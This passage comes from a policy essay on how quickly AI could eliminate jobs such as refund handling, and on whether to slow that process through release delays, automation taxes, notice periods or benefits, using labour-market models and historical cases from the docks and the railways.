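| 5% | $5.50 | $4.50 | Model and checker | $4 |
| 3% | $3.50 | $4.50 | Model alone | $0 |
| 1% | $1.50 | $4.50 | Model alone | $0 |

Cutting the model's error rate from 8% to 5% changes nothing for the workers. Cutting it again, from 5% to 3%, saves the firm only a dollar per dispute but eliminates all the workers' wages. If the firm has already set up the model with checkers, it can drop the checkers soon after the better model comes out, so the release date determines when the jobs are lost.

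Tractors also spread slowly. Farmers in the American Wheat Belt adopted them in the 1920s, but they took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt, Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee. He cited the economist Daniel Gross, who found that tractors spread widely only once they were general enough for other kinds of farming. The delay in the Corn Belt was due at least partly to the limits of early tractors.

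One reply is that different tasks have different thresholds, so AI crosses them at different times. Researchers at MIT led by Neil Thompson and Matthias Mertens examined thousands of work tasks and found AI's abilities rising steadily across them, according to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026). The evaluation group METR had instead found models going from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years, jumps that MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026) calls "crashing waves". But even if the MIT researchers are right about the economy as a whole, a steady average can hide sudden changes in particular occupations, including a refund agent's.

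The other reply is that reliability improves slowly, so we should expect few releases to cross a threshold. Tawil reports Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that OpenAI's models from late 2025 were not much more reliable than those from a year and a half earlier. This is true as far as it goes, but it undercuts the claim that readiness is what holds firms back, because employers waiting for a model that makes fewer mistakes depend on when it is released.

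### If ordinary automation comes first

The two sides could each be right about a different period. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht expects AI to look like earlier automation at first. Agents take over narrow tasks, people manage them and do the rest, and cheaper services bring in more customers. A second phase begins when agents become autonomous enough that no tasks are left for people in the fields where agents work well, and general enough that displaced workers have few other fields to move to. A firm made up entirely of agents might then sell finished software or refund processing with no people involved. Leicht guesses that the phases will be about five years apart, because training agents for vaguely defined work is difficult and expensive and because political backlash will slow agent firms.

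Pass-through would probably be low in the first phase, when firms still have to organize work around both people and machines, and much higher in the second. Leicht worries that governments will see stable employment in the early years and conclude that the larger fears were wrong. Governments could misjudge release dates in the same way, since they would learn little about a delay in 2031 from one that saved no jobs in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor leave some room for this, acknowledging in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

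## The case for slowing workplace adoption instead

If developers stopped releasing models, employers could still cut jobs with the ones they have. People who hold the third view accept this, but they think the speed of job losses matters and that governments should try to slow them by acting on employers and workers instead of developers.

Supporters of slowing adoption mainly argue that delaying releases is a crude measure, because the same model has harmful and harmless uses. A model that settles refunds for a support firm may also help a pharmacist check a prescription or a small shop write to customers abroad, and a delay keeps it from all of them. A rule about refund desks affects only those desks, and it also covers models already on sale.

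### Brakes, steers, buffers and shifts

The broadest version of this approach is *Getting to all-of-the-above*, a June 2026 report from the Washington think tank Brookings. It sorts policies into four types. Brakes slow the automation of jobs. Steers push employers towards uses of AI that make workers more valuable, and workers towards less vulnerable occupations such as skilled nursing. Buffers, such as unemployment insurance and retraining, reduce the harm to people who lose their jobs. Shifts are deeper changes, like a shorter working week or a public fund that gives everyone a share of AI wealth.

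Brookings is clear that brakes should slow automation without necessarily discouraging firms from using AI. It lists these examples, mostly from American states:

- In 2025 Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania have introduced copies.
- California law now defines community college faculty as human.
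- A California law of 2024 requires human judgement where algorithms shape sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer pays for treatment. Several other states have followed.
- Bills in a range of states would make employers assess the effects of automation before they change core job functions, or stop them from requiring workers to train AI on their own voice, likeness or art.
- Hollywood screenwriters won limits on AI in their 2023 contract after a long strike.

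Pending bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states would protect a wider range of occupations, including teachers, media workers and commercial truck drivers. The truck-driver bills come closest to limiting driverless vehicles to protect jobs.

None of these measures would help a refund agent. Many of them exist mainly to protect patients and consumers, and Brookings notes that they cover judgements relatively few people have ever made. Few workers can follow the screenwriters' example, because unions represent just under 6% of private-sector employees and the jobs most exposed to AI are the least unionised. Brookings thinks that organisational friction has done most to hold back disruption so far, and that regulation and bargaining power have done little. If drop-in agents reduce that friction, there will be few laws to slow adoption in its place.

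### Why firms may automate more than is good for them

A sceptic could ask why employers need a brake at all, since a firm that cuts too many jobs pays for its own mistake. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, answer that it pays for only a small part of it. Their mechanism works through the money that displaced workers no longer spend:

1. A firm that gives a worker's job to AI saves *s*, the difference between the wage *w* and the cost of the AI.
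2. The worker recovers a share *η* of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on what the industry sells, so the industry loses sales of *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*.
3. The industry's *N* firms split those lost sales equally. The firm that cut the job bears *ℓ*/*N*, and its rivals bear the rest.
4. Each further job is harder to automate. When a firm has automated a share *α* of its jobs, the next one costs an extra *kα* to integrate.

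Each firm therefore automates until *kα* = *s* − *ℓ*/*N*. If the firms could decide together, they would stop at *kα* = *s* − *ℓ*. The gap in *α* is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, which grows with the number of competitors.

Suppose the wage is $100, AI costs $30, workers recover 30% of lost wages and spend half their income on the industry's products, and *k* is $100. Each job cut saves the employer $70 and reduces the industry's sales by $35.

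| Firms in the industry | Lost sales that fall on the firm cutting the job | Jobs each firm automates | Jobs they would automate if they decided together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $35.00 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | $17.50 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 7 | $5.00 | 65% | 35% |
| 50 | $0.70 | 69.3% | 35% |

If all seven firms automate to 65%, each gains $1.63 per original job compared with no automation. If they all stopped at 35%, each would gain $6.13. But a firm that stops at 35% while the other six go to 65% loses $2.88 per job, so no firm wants to be the first to stop there. An agreement to stop at 35% would be hard to keep, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

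The size of the effect depends heavily on *λ*, the share of their income that workers spend on their industry's products. A share of half is unrealistic for refund agents. At 2%, the gap with seven firms falls from 30 percentage points to 1.2. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because laid-off workers also spend less everywhere else. That is reasonable, but governments and central banks can partly offset a fall in spending across the whole economy. The paper acknowledges that the effect may be too small to detect if displaced workers find new jobs quickly enough.

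This is a one-period model, so it explains how much firms automate but little about how fast. Speed can still matter through *η*. If 4,000 agents look for work at once, each is likely to recover less of her old wage than if 1,000 do, so more sales are lost. The model also gives some support to pacing releases, because the gap widens when AI produces more per task than a person does. Each firm then also automates to take customers from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when every firm does it.

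The American tax code also encourages excessive automation, even without any loss of spending. As a 2023 Brookings commentary points out, it favours investment in software over labour, so a firm may replace a worker even where the machine is hardly better. Correcting that would remove a subsidy for faster automation, which is easier to justify than a new penalty.

### What the main instruments do

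| Instrument | Effect on the speed of job losses | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary tax on automation | Prevents replacements that save less than the tax | Replacements that save more |
| Notice period | Postpones each layoff by a fixed time | The number of jobs lost, and cuts through attrition |
| Limit on replacing staff in named jobs | Stops replacement in those jobs while it lasts | Every other job |
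| Wage insurance | None directly, but it can move people into new work sooner | The employer's decision |
| Longer unemployment benefits | None | The employer's decision, and people who have never had a job |

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare six remedies and find that only a tax on each automated task closes the gap. The tax would be $30 a task in the seven-firm example. Retraining and giving workers shares in their firm narrow the gap. A universal basic income or a tax on profits has no effect on it, because neither changes what a firm gains by automating one more job. The tax should fall over time as displaced workers find jobs, and some other models of an optimal robot tax also make it temporary. Bill Gates suggested a robot tax almost a decade ago, both to slow automation and to pay for retraining. New York legislators have proposed taxing firms that replace workers, or denying them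 subsidies, which Brookings classes as steering.

A fixed tax can lose its effect as models improve. Suppose a firm saves $1 on each disputed refund by dropping its human checker once the model's error rate falls to 3%. A tax of $1.50 on every dispute that a model settles alone would keep the checker employed. If the error rate then fell to 1%, dropping the checker would save $3 per dispute, and the firm would save money even after paying the tax.

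Notice periods are less ambitious but more certain. US federal law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. If the support firm lays off 80 of its 200 agents at one site, those agents get two more months of pay and know that they need to look for work. If one third of a release delay passes through to layoffs, a six-month delay would also give them two months, but without warning them, and it would withhold the model from everybody else. Several current bills, including a bipartisan one in Congress, would require firms to disclose layoffs caused by AI. Disclosure alone would not delay layoffs, but it would help governments decide when to act.

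Limits on AI use in specific jobs are the strongest way to slow adoption, but also the easiest to apply to the wrong jobs. The case for them is best where people value the human being as well as the service. Brookings' *A people first vision for the future of work* describes a future in which society invests the gains from AI in well-trained teachers, unhurried nurses and human care workers. For other work, it is hard to know which jobs to protect. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of a subsidy for radiologists who turn out not to need it, and recommends strengthening general programmes that help whoever loses a job.

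Wage insurance is one of these. If a refund agent who earned $45,000 finds work at $35,000, insurance covering half the gap would pay her $5,000 a year. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* recommends a federal scheme because retraining alone may not restore the income of many mid- and late-career workers. Wage insurance wouldn't slow the job cuts. In the seven-firm example, doubling the share of lost wages that workers recover, from 30% to 60%, raises automation slightly, from 65% to 67% of jobs. But the level that would be best for the firms as a group rises from 35% to 50%, so the excess falls from 30 percentage points to 17.

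Longer unemployment benefits have moved furthest in Congress, but they are still only a bill. In October, Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden proposed extending benefits from the current maximum of 26 weeks to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). In the region that loses 4,000 jobs at once and can absorb 1,000 workers a year, 3,000 people would still be jobless when a year of benefits ran out. A shock confined to one occupation might also never push the unemployment rate to 8.5%. Monroe (2026) argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would need other policies too. In November, her think tank, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, followed with *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), which argues that uncertainty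 about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers today.

### Docks and locomotives

American unions have bargained over the pace of automation before. Until 1960, union rules did much to slow automation on the Pacific coast docks. They limited how much cargo a sling could carry, set the size of work gangs, and sometimes required men to handle the same goods more than once. The dockworkers' union, the ILWU, gave up many of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could then bring in machines, change working methods and stop hiring men they didn't need, provided they did not overload individual workers.

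In return, the employers paid $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million. The fund paid for early retirement and guaranteed a minimum number of paid hours a week, but only if mechanisation, rather than a fall in trade, had reduced the work. The guarantee covered "present fully registered" men, "minus attrition", so it shrank as they left and did not extend to their successors.

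The guarantee was hardly tested under that agreement. Trade boomed in the early 1960s, largely because of the Vietnam War, and the fund still held $13 million when the agreement expired in 1966, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*. The union voted to pay $1,200 to each of 10,000 full-time longshoremen, and the next agreement dropped the guarantee of a 35-hour week.

Then containers sharply reduced the work. About 15,000 dockworkers struck for a total of 134 days in 1971 and 1972, partly over who should pack the containers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). The settlement guaranteed eligible class A workers 36 hours' pay a week and class B workers 18. It also imposed a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outside workers packed within 50 miles of a port, but a federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May 1972. A 1973 agreement allowed cuts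 to the registered workforce only through attrition, unless circumstances were unusual and both sides agreed.

The 1960 deal probably sped up mechanisation, because the union sold its power to hold it back. The deal did slow job losses among existing members. The dockworkers could make this trade because they controlled their workplace, and few refund agents control theirs.

Rules that slowed job losses lasted longer on the railways. A 1937 agreement placed firemen on most diesel locomotives, even though their job on steam engines had been to shovel coal, which diesels did not use. Congress sent the dispute over these jobs to compulsory arbitration in 1963. Arbitration Board No. 282 let railways abolish about nine in ten firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Men with at least ten years' service could generally stay until they left, while those with less than two years could lose their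 jobs with severance pay. The board's award expired in 1966, and the dispute continued until a 1972 agreement let the remaining freight jobs disappear through attrition.

Railway firemen's jobs lasted for years after steam had gone, even though nobody delayed the diesel engine to protect them. This supports the claim that governments and unions can slow job losses without slowing the technology. But the railways spent 35 years paying for a job they considered unnecessary. Unlike some employers, ports and railway lines also can't move elsewhere to escape an agreement.

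### Evasion, relocation and newcomers

Companies can move some work, such as handling refunds, to another country. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax in one country could push AI adoption offshore, and suggest international coordination or a border charge like those in carbon policy. Such a charge would be harder to collect on a chat service than on a shipment of steel. Measures to slow adoption are therefore likely to work best where the work must be done locally, as in trucking, nursing and teaching.

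Firms can also avoid a tax without moving. A tax on replacing workers would miss a start-up that handles refunds with AI and ten employees, because it never had anyone to replace. A tax on all AI use, as some have proposed, would cover the start-up, but it would also apply to the harmless uses that this approach is supposed to spare.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that tax authorities can inspect payrolls and purchasing records, and that even an imprecise tax does a lot of good. In the seven-firm example, a tax at half the correct rate recovers three quarters of the profit that firms lose by automating too much, provided the government returns the revenue to them. That answers the worry about setting the wrong rate, but inspectors would still have to decide whether particular uses of AI replaced people, and do so across a great many employers, whereas only a few developers release frontier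 models. Notice periods and unemployment benefits avoid this problem because they apply to any layoff, whatever caused it.

The more serious objection is that using attrition to slow job losses protects current staff but harms people who want to join them. On the docks, class B workers got half the guarantee that class A workers got. If the Stanford finding of falling employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations holds up, it suggests that newcomers are already bearing much of the harm.

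One reply is that a 24-year-old can change occupations more easily than a 55-year-old, but that holds only if other occupations are hiring. She also may not have worked long enough to claim unemployment benefits. Wyden's bill would cover more kinds of workers. Steers could do more for her, especially paid apprenticeships, which Brookings says have support in both parties. A union or government that negotiates attrition for existing staff could also ask the employer to keep some entry-level places open.

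## Does a slower transition do less harm?

Pacing can help workers only if the same number of job losses does more harm when they happen quickly. This was almost certain to be true in the hypothetical region with 50 support firms, because the region could place only 1,000 people a year in new jobs. Everyone in that example eventually found work, but real people also run down their savings, accept worse jobs or stop looking. Economists have built several models that include these effects, and in most of them speed matters. The models differ on how much it matters and on whether the benefit to workers is worth waiting longer for the productivity gains.

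### The same job losses at two speeds

To isolate the effect of speed, an economist has to hold the eventual amount of automation fixed. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, does this with the S-shaped curve that economists often use for diffusion:

d*a*/d*t* = *κa*(1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the share of eventual adoption that firms have already reached, and *κ* sets the pace. Levy Yeyati assumes that AI will eventually take over 35% of the economy's work and that firms have so far gone a tenth of the way. The share of the workforce that loses its jobs in a year is then

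0.35 × *κa*(1 − *a*).

The rate of job loss peaks halfway through the transition, when *a* is one half, at 0.35 × *κ*/4. The total doesn't depend on *κ*, because the remaining 90% of adoption displaces 31.5% of the workforce at any speed.

The table shows the main comparison, between a slow transition (*κ* = 0.30) and a fast one (*κ* = 1), for a workforce of 1,000 people.

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
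| Years to get from 10% to 90% of eventual adoption | 14.6 | 4.4 |
| People who lose their jobs over the whole transition | 315 | 315 |
| People who lose their jobs per year at the peak | 26 | 88 |
| Share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| People who leave the labour force for good | 25 | 82 |

In the model, the fast transition permanently pushes 57 more people in every 1,000 out of work than the slow one, although AI ends up doing the same amount of work in both. Only the 26.0% on the fast path is a prediction, because Levy Yeyati set up the model to produce about 8% on the slow path, to match a January 2024 survey of 1,425 displaced American workers.

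### How the queue makes people give up

The difference arises because displaced workers have to share a limited adjustment capacity. If *U* people are waiting and the economy can place at most *Z* of them a year, the number who find new work in a year is

*Z*(1 − e^(−1.26*U*/*Z*)).

The 1.26 comes from a federal training programme's records and means that a worker with no queue ahead of her needs about nine and a half months. Levy Yeyati's central case sets *Z* at 26 people a year per 1,000 workers, which equals the peak rate of job loss on the slow path. The table shows what happens as the queue grows.

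| People waiting, per 1,000 workers | Placed per year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 years |
| 50 | 24 | 2.1 years |
| 100 | 26 | 3.8 years |
| 150 | 26 | 5.7 years |

Five years into the fast transition, 295 people have lost their jobs and at most 131 of them can have found new ones. If nobody gave up looking, at least 164 would still be out of work, and someone who lost their job at that point could expect to wait more than six years for another.

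Many workers give up waiting and leave the labour force. A waiting worker occasionally gets the chance to leave, perhaps by going on disability insurance or retiring early. She compares that with the value of staying, which depends on how long she expects to wait and what the next job will pay. A long queue makes staying less attractive, and so does a rush of newly placed workers, because they push down pay in the occupations they enter.

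Levy Yeyati bases his figure for how strongly people react on research into American unemployment benefits. In that research, ten extra weeks of benefits cut the monthly rate at which the long-term unemployed left the labour force by about half a percentage point, from roughly 9%. He assumes that a quarter of this effect is permanent, though changing that share hardly affects his results.

The queue also explains why employers might choose the wrong speed. On the slow path, a job loss at the peak costs society about 2.5 years of average earnings. The worker bears roughly half of that, and the rest falls on other people whose wait for a job she lengthens. A job loss five years later costs only about 1.2 years of earnings, partly because Levy Yeyati discounts later losses. An employer who pays none of this has no reason to wait, even when waiting would cost the firm little and greatly reduce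 workers' losses.

### Whether the faster path pays for itself

A faster transition also delivers the productivity gains sooner, so it might be worth the extra damage. Levy Yeyati calculates that, at the central capacity, full adoption must raise labour productivity by at least 7.2% for the fast path to yield higher welfare, and by at least 12.0% for it to yield higher market output. The welfare threshold is lower because the welfare measure values the free time of people who leave the labour force at 58% of the earnings they give up.

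Levy Yeyati uses three outside estimates of AI's productivity gain: 1.4%, from the hours workers say they save, and 4.1% and 9.4%, from the OECD's lower and upper cases. Only the OECD's upper case justifies the fast path on welfare at the central capacity, and none of the three does on market output. These estimates may well be too low, since the OECD's date from 2024 and models have improved a lot since then. But if AI can do more, it will probably also displace more people, which raises the gain needed to justify the fast path. When Levy Yeyati assumes that AI takes over 45% of work instead of 35%, the welfare break-even rises from 7.2% to 9.9%. At 25%, it drops to 3.8%.

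The break-even also depends on capacity, and the relationship is hump-shaped.

| Most people the economy can place per year, per 1,000 workers | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 26 | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 13 | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 7 | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 4 | 7.6% | 13.6% |

Speed does the most harm when the economy has a middling capacity to place displaced workers. With plenty of capacity, even the fast transition creates only a modest queue. As capacity shrinks, outcomes worsen faster on the fast path than on the slow one. When the economy can place only 13 people a year, 24.4% of displaced workers give up for good on the slow path and 45.3% on the fast one. In the bottom rows of the table, where capacity is lowest, workers are worse off than in the middle rows, but a smaller part of their loss is due to speed because the slow path is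 also very bad.

Slowing the transition helps most when a country can cope with gradual change but not abrupt change. It helps less if the labour market is very well prepared, or so badly prepared that it couldn't cope even with gradual change.

None of this identifies the best speed. The April draft of *Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), published by the Inter-American Development Bank, claimed that welfare is highest when the transition is slower than the market would make it. The November version drops that claim and compares particular speeds instead. The welfare measure also counts a displaced worker's dollar the same as anyone else's, so a reader who cares more about the people who lose out should want a larger gain before accepting the fast path.

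### Workers who can't borrow

Even with no queue, speed can matter because workers may not have enough savings to cover a temporary loss of income. A worker who loses her job and will recover within ten years could in principle borrow against her later income and live much as before, but few banks will lend to her on those terms. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) show in *Inefficient Automation* that this difficulty in borrowing makes firms automate too quickly, even if society doesn't care about inequality.

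A firm deciding when to automate discounts future profits at the market interest rate. At 5% a year, it values a dollar in ten years at about 61 cents today. A displaced worker with no savings values that future dollar at less than that. Automation lowers her income when she needs it most, and the firm doesn't take this into account. Delaying some automation shifts some of her income to those years from later ones, when she values it less.

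Beraja and Zorzi fit the model to American wages since 1980. Without intervention, automation is halfway complete after 16 years. The best policy, a tax on automation, extends this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and fades to roughly zero by year 25. Workers in automated occupations gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%.

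That is a small gain for adding six years to the halfway point. A 2022 draft by Beraja and Zorzi put the gain at 4%, twenty times as much, so the size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. Other ways of achieving the same thing might also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that the government would have to pay the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000 in wage supplements to make her equally well off.

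### Taxing a technology and slowing it down

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) also recommends a temporary tax, but on grounds of fairness. In their model, a new technology keeps getting cheaper and lowers wages in the jobs it can do, while workers move to other jobs at a steady rate. Everyone is better off in the long run, but workers who haven't yet moved lose income in the meantime.

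If we count only the benefit to those workers, the best tax on the technology is roughly the product of three numbers:

1. the wages of people still in the threatened jobs, divided by what firms spend on the technology
2. how much more a dollar is worth to those people than to the average person
3. the percentage by which their wages fall when firms use 1% more of the technology

Suppose the wages of workers in the threatened jobs total twice what firms spend on the technology, a dollar is worth 20% more to these workers, and 1% more technology lowers their pay by 0.25%. The tax is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 10%. It should fall over time as people leave those jobs.

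Lehr and Restrepo apply their full formula to the automation of routine work in offices, shops and factories. They find that a tax of 7.5% to 10% between 1985 and 1995, falling to 1% no earlier than 2020, would have eliminated the losses of affected workers. They also study Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5% in the two years from 1990. They think Colombia should have kept about a quarter of the original tariffs until 2000. The rapid cut would have made sense only if about 20% of workers could leave the exposed industries each year, and the evidence suggests that about 3% could.

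Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles also arrive at a temporary tax in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). The tax is meant to help people who chose their occupations before they knew what robots could do. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas summarise it, the best robot tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and young people choose their occupations with that knowledge.

Lehr and Restrepo warn against treating this as a case for slower technology. Suppose AI saves a firm $10 on some refunds and 50 cents on others. A $1 tax on each refund handled by AI stops the firm from using AI where it saves 50 cents but not where it saves $10, so society gives up little. The government collects $1 on each refund AI still handles and can give that money to the workers. If the technology is delayed instead, the firm also loses the $10 savings in the meantime, and the government collects nothing. Lehr and Restrepo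 find no overall gain from slower technological progress in either routine automation or Chinese import competition, even with no tax in place.

This result probably weakens the case for protecting jobs through release dates more than any other, but it doesn't settle the question. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, a worker's chance of moving doesn't depend on how many others are trying to move, so slower progress can't improve that chance by reducing the number who try at once. They also find that slower progress is more likely to help when a technology arrives quickly than when it starts slowly. Routine automation took two decades, and AI may arrive faster.

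### Moving to another job

Workers can also adjust by changing occupation, which takes time. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) estimates how much of a fall in relative demand for an occupation can be absorbed by workers moving to other jobs. The rest lowers the occupation's relative pay.

When firms gradually automated routine work from 1985, workers moving between jobs absorbed about two thirds of the shift in demand. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, such moves would absorb less than one third at first and another third over the following two decades. Suppose demand for refund agents fell by 30% relative to demand for other workers. If the change were gradual, agents leaving for other jobs would absorb about 20 points of that fall, and lower relative pay would absorb the other 10. If it were fast, lower relative pay would initially absorb more than 20 points.

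In both cases the labour market eventually absorbs about two thirds of the shift, so by Fan's estimates speed mainly affects the decades in between. Changing occupations is hard at any speed because automation tends to affect similar occupations at the same time. A refund agent's skills are most useful in other office jobs, and AI is changing those too.

### The attrition threshold

These models treat displacement as a single flow, but it matters to a refund agent whether her employer lays her off or just doesn't replace a colleague who leaves. Korinek and colleagues build this difference into *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Each month, employers of office and professional workers work out how many people they want at the current wage. They first leave vacancies unfilled, and then lay off whoever is still surplus:

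layoffs = surplus staff − quits, or zero if quits are larger.

Speed matters a great deal above this threshold. In the model, 0.63% of office and professional workers normally quit each month. Suppose a group of employers has 10,000 such workers, about 63 of whom quit each month, and wants to eliminate 1,200 posts. For simplicity, the table keeps monthly quits constant, although they would fall slightly as the workforce shrinks.

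| Time taken to eliminate 1,200 posts | Posts cut per month | Posts covered by quits | Layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 50 | 1,200 | 0 |
| 12 months | 100 | 756 | 444 |
| 6 months | 200 | 378 | 822 |
| 1 month | 1,200 | 63 | 1,137 |

However, the threshold changes when jobs are scarce, because people are less willing to quit. Korinek and colleagues estimate that 55% of normal quits depend on job prospects. If the chance of finding work halves, quits in this example fall from 63 a month to about 46. Even the 24-month plan then needs around 100 layoffs, at a time when new jobs are harder to find.

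The model's quit rate is also much lower than the 20% a year assumed in the earlier example of the support firms. Korinek and colleagues derive theirs from people who pass through unemployment, so it leaves out those who go straight from one employer to another. Such moves help a single firm that wants to shrink, but not when all 50 firms are shrinking, because an agent who leaves one support firm for another still needs a job there. The earlier example was therefore too optimistic if many of the departing agents were going to one of the other 49 firms.

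Even below the threshold, unemployment can rise without a single layoff, because jobseekers have fewer vacancies to apply for.

The three scenarios give an idea of the amounts involved. Each covers the period from mid-2026 to the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
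| Change in office and professional employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Office and professional pay compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment among all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the substantial scenario, office and professional employment falls by an average of about 0.1% a month, far below the normal quit rate. Most of the extra unemployment probably comes from employers posting fewer vacancies. In the extreme scenario, the average fall is about 0.6% a month, just under the normal quit rate. But most of the change comes after 2027, and fewer people quit as jobs become scarce, so job cuts exceed quits and employers turn to layoffs. If the same fall were spread evenly, there would be far fewer layoffs, though jobseekers would still struggle.

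Speed alone doesn't explain the differences between these scenarios. The extreme scenario also has more automation than the modest one, has no new tasks for people, and makes it harder to change occupation. Korinek and colleagues designed it this way to show a range of possible futures.

Unemployment also depends on how quickly pay adjusts. Each year in the central version, office and professional pay closes half the gap to the level that would keep everybody employed. In the extreme scenario, unemployment in these occupations would be 2.6% if pay adjusted at once, but pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If pay hardly adjusted, unemployment would reach 24%. A slower transition could therefore lead to smaller pay cuts instead of fewer layoffs, and a government that watched only the unemployment rate would miss the benefit.

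### What a layoff costs

A laid-off worker usually loses far more than the pay she misses while looking for another job. Korinek and colleagues put the typical pay cut for displaced workers who find new work at 10% to 20%, with the largest losses among those who change occupation. In their model, a displaced office worker who moves into another kind of job immediately earns the going wage there, so the model leaves out these losses and understates the harm in all three scenarios.

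Older workers fare worse after losing a job. In the 2024 survey that Levy Yeyati used, displaced workers under 35 who had found new jobs earned about 5% less than before. The loss was about 8% for those aged 35 to 54 and 26% for those aged 55 to 67. By his measure, 18% of older displaced workers had left the labour force, compared with 4% of the youngest group.

Losing a job also tends to do more harm when unemployment is high. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following two decades, men laid off when national unemployment was below 6% lost an average of 1.4 years of their previous earnings, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years.

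This is the best direct evidence that the same layoff does more harm when many other people are looking for work. It fits the idea of a queue and doesn't depend on assumptions about training capacity. But unemployment above 8% means a recession, when demand is weak across the economy. A wave of AI layoffs could come during a boom, as in the extreme scenario, where jobs outside offices multiply and pay a third more than they would without AI. Displaced agents would then face heavy competition for office work but not for jobs as electricians, provided they could learn the trade. The doubling is therefore better evidence about general slumps than about a shock to one group of occupations.

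### If the end point moves

The case for slowing down is simplest if the amount of automation is fixed, but a slower transition may end with less automation. Given more time, people may invent more new kinds of work. According to Korinek and colleagues, earlier research found that new tasks for American workers appeared about as fast as old ones were automated between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast over the next three decades. If new work appears independently of automation, slower automation gives it a chance to catch up, and Levy Yeyati's comparison understates the benefit. But waiting for new work achieves nothing if it appears only because firms automate.

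AI may keep improving well past the point at which it can do 35% of today's work. The S-shaped curve ends with a long quiet period in which the queue empties, but that period never comes if one wave of automation follows another. Slowing down would still help by keeping each year's job losses below what the economy can absorb, though it would have to continue for as long as AI kept improving. A single postponement would produce the same queue a year later, as in the postponed row of the region's table.

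### Slow declines hurt too

Workers can also suffer badly in a gradual decline. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that Americans who held routine jobs in 1985 had 16% less wage growth by 2007 than similar workers elsewhere, although firms automated those jobs over two decades. They calculate that only about 2.7% of workers a year moved out of the disrupted jobs. If another 2% a year retired, half of the original group would still have been there after nearly 15 years, the length of Levy Yeyati's entire slow transition.

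Levy Yeyati assumes that a displaced worker can retrain and find a job within ten months if there is no queue, whereas Lehr and Restrepo's workers remain stuck for years even without one. If Lehr and Restrepo are closer to the truth, almost any realistic transition is too fast for people in mid-career, and slowing it by a few months would hardly help them, though the delay might help people who haven't yet chosen an occupation.

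Chinese competition was also gradual, at least until 2000. Over 16 years, the average worker in an exposed industry lost about half a year's earnings compared with workers elsewhere. Whole regions suffered and received little compensation. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that payments from the federal programme for workers hurt by trade rose by less than one cent for every dollar of lost earnings.

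A slow decline can encourage people to stay too long in a threatened occupation. If protection keeps wages up, workers have less reason to leave, so Lehr and Restrepo recommend withdrawing the tax sooner when workers respond strongly to pay. Their model also assumes that every new worker starts in a safe job. In reality, a 22-year-old may take a job handling refunds because the local support firm is still hiring, then lose it in her thirties when the work disappears. Attrition would prevent this, because a firm that doesn't replace leavers wouldn't hire her, but she would then need to find a first job elsewhere.

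These are good reasons to doubt that going slowly is enough, but they are weaker arguments for going fast. Nobody has shown that routine workers would have done better if their jobs had disappeared in five years. Fan's comparison suggests they would have done worse for the first couple of decades, even though the automation of routine work left pay in the most exposed occupations up to 50% below pay in the unexposed ones.

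### Nobody has measured the capacity

The most serious weakness in Levy Yeyati's result is that it depends most on adjustment capacity, which he assumes. He acknowledges this and reports results for a range of values because he has no estimate. He also chose the formula for how the queue slows down. Another common formula gives nearly the same break-even, but both assume a fixed limit on how many people the economy can place in jobs each year.

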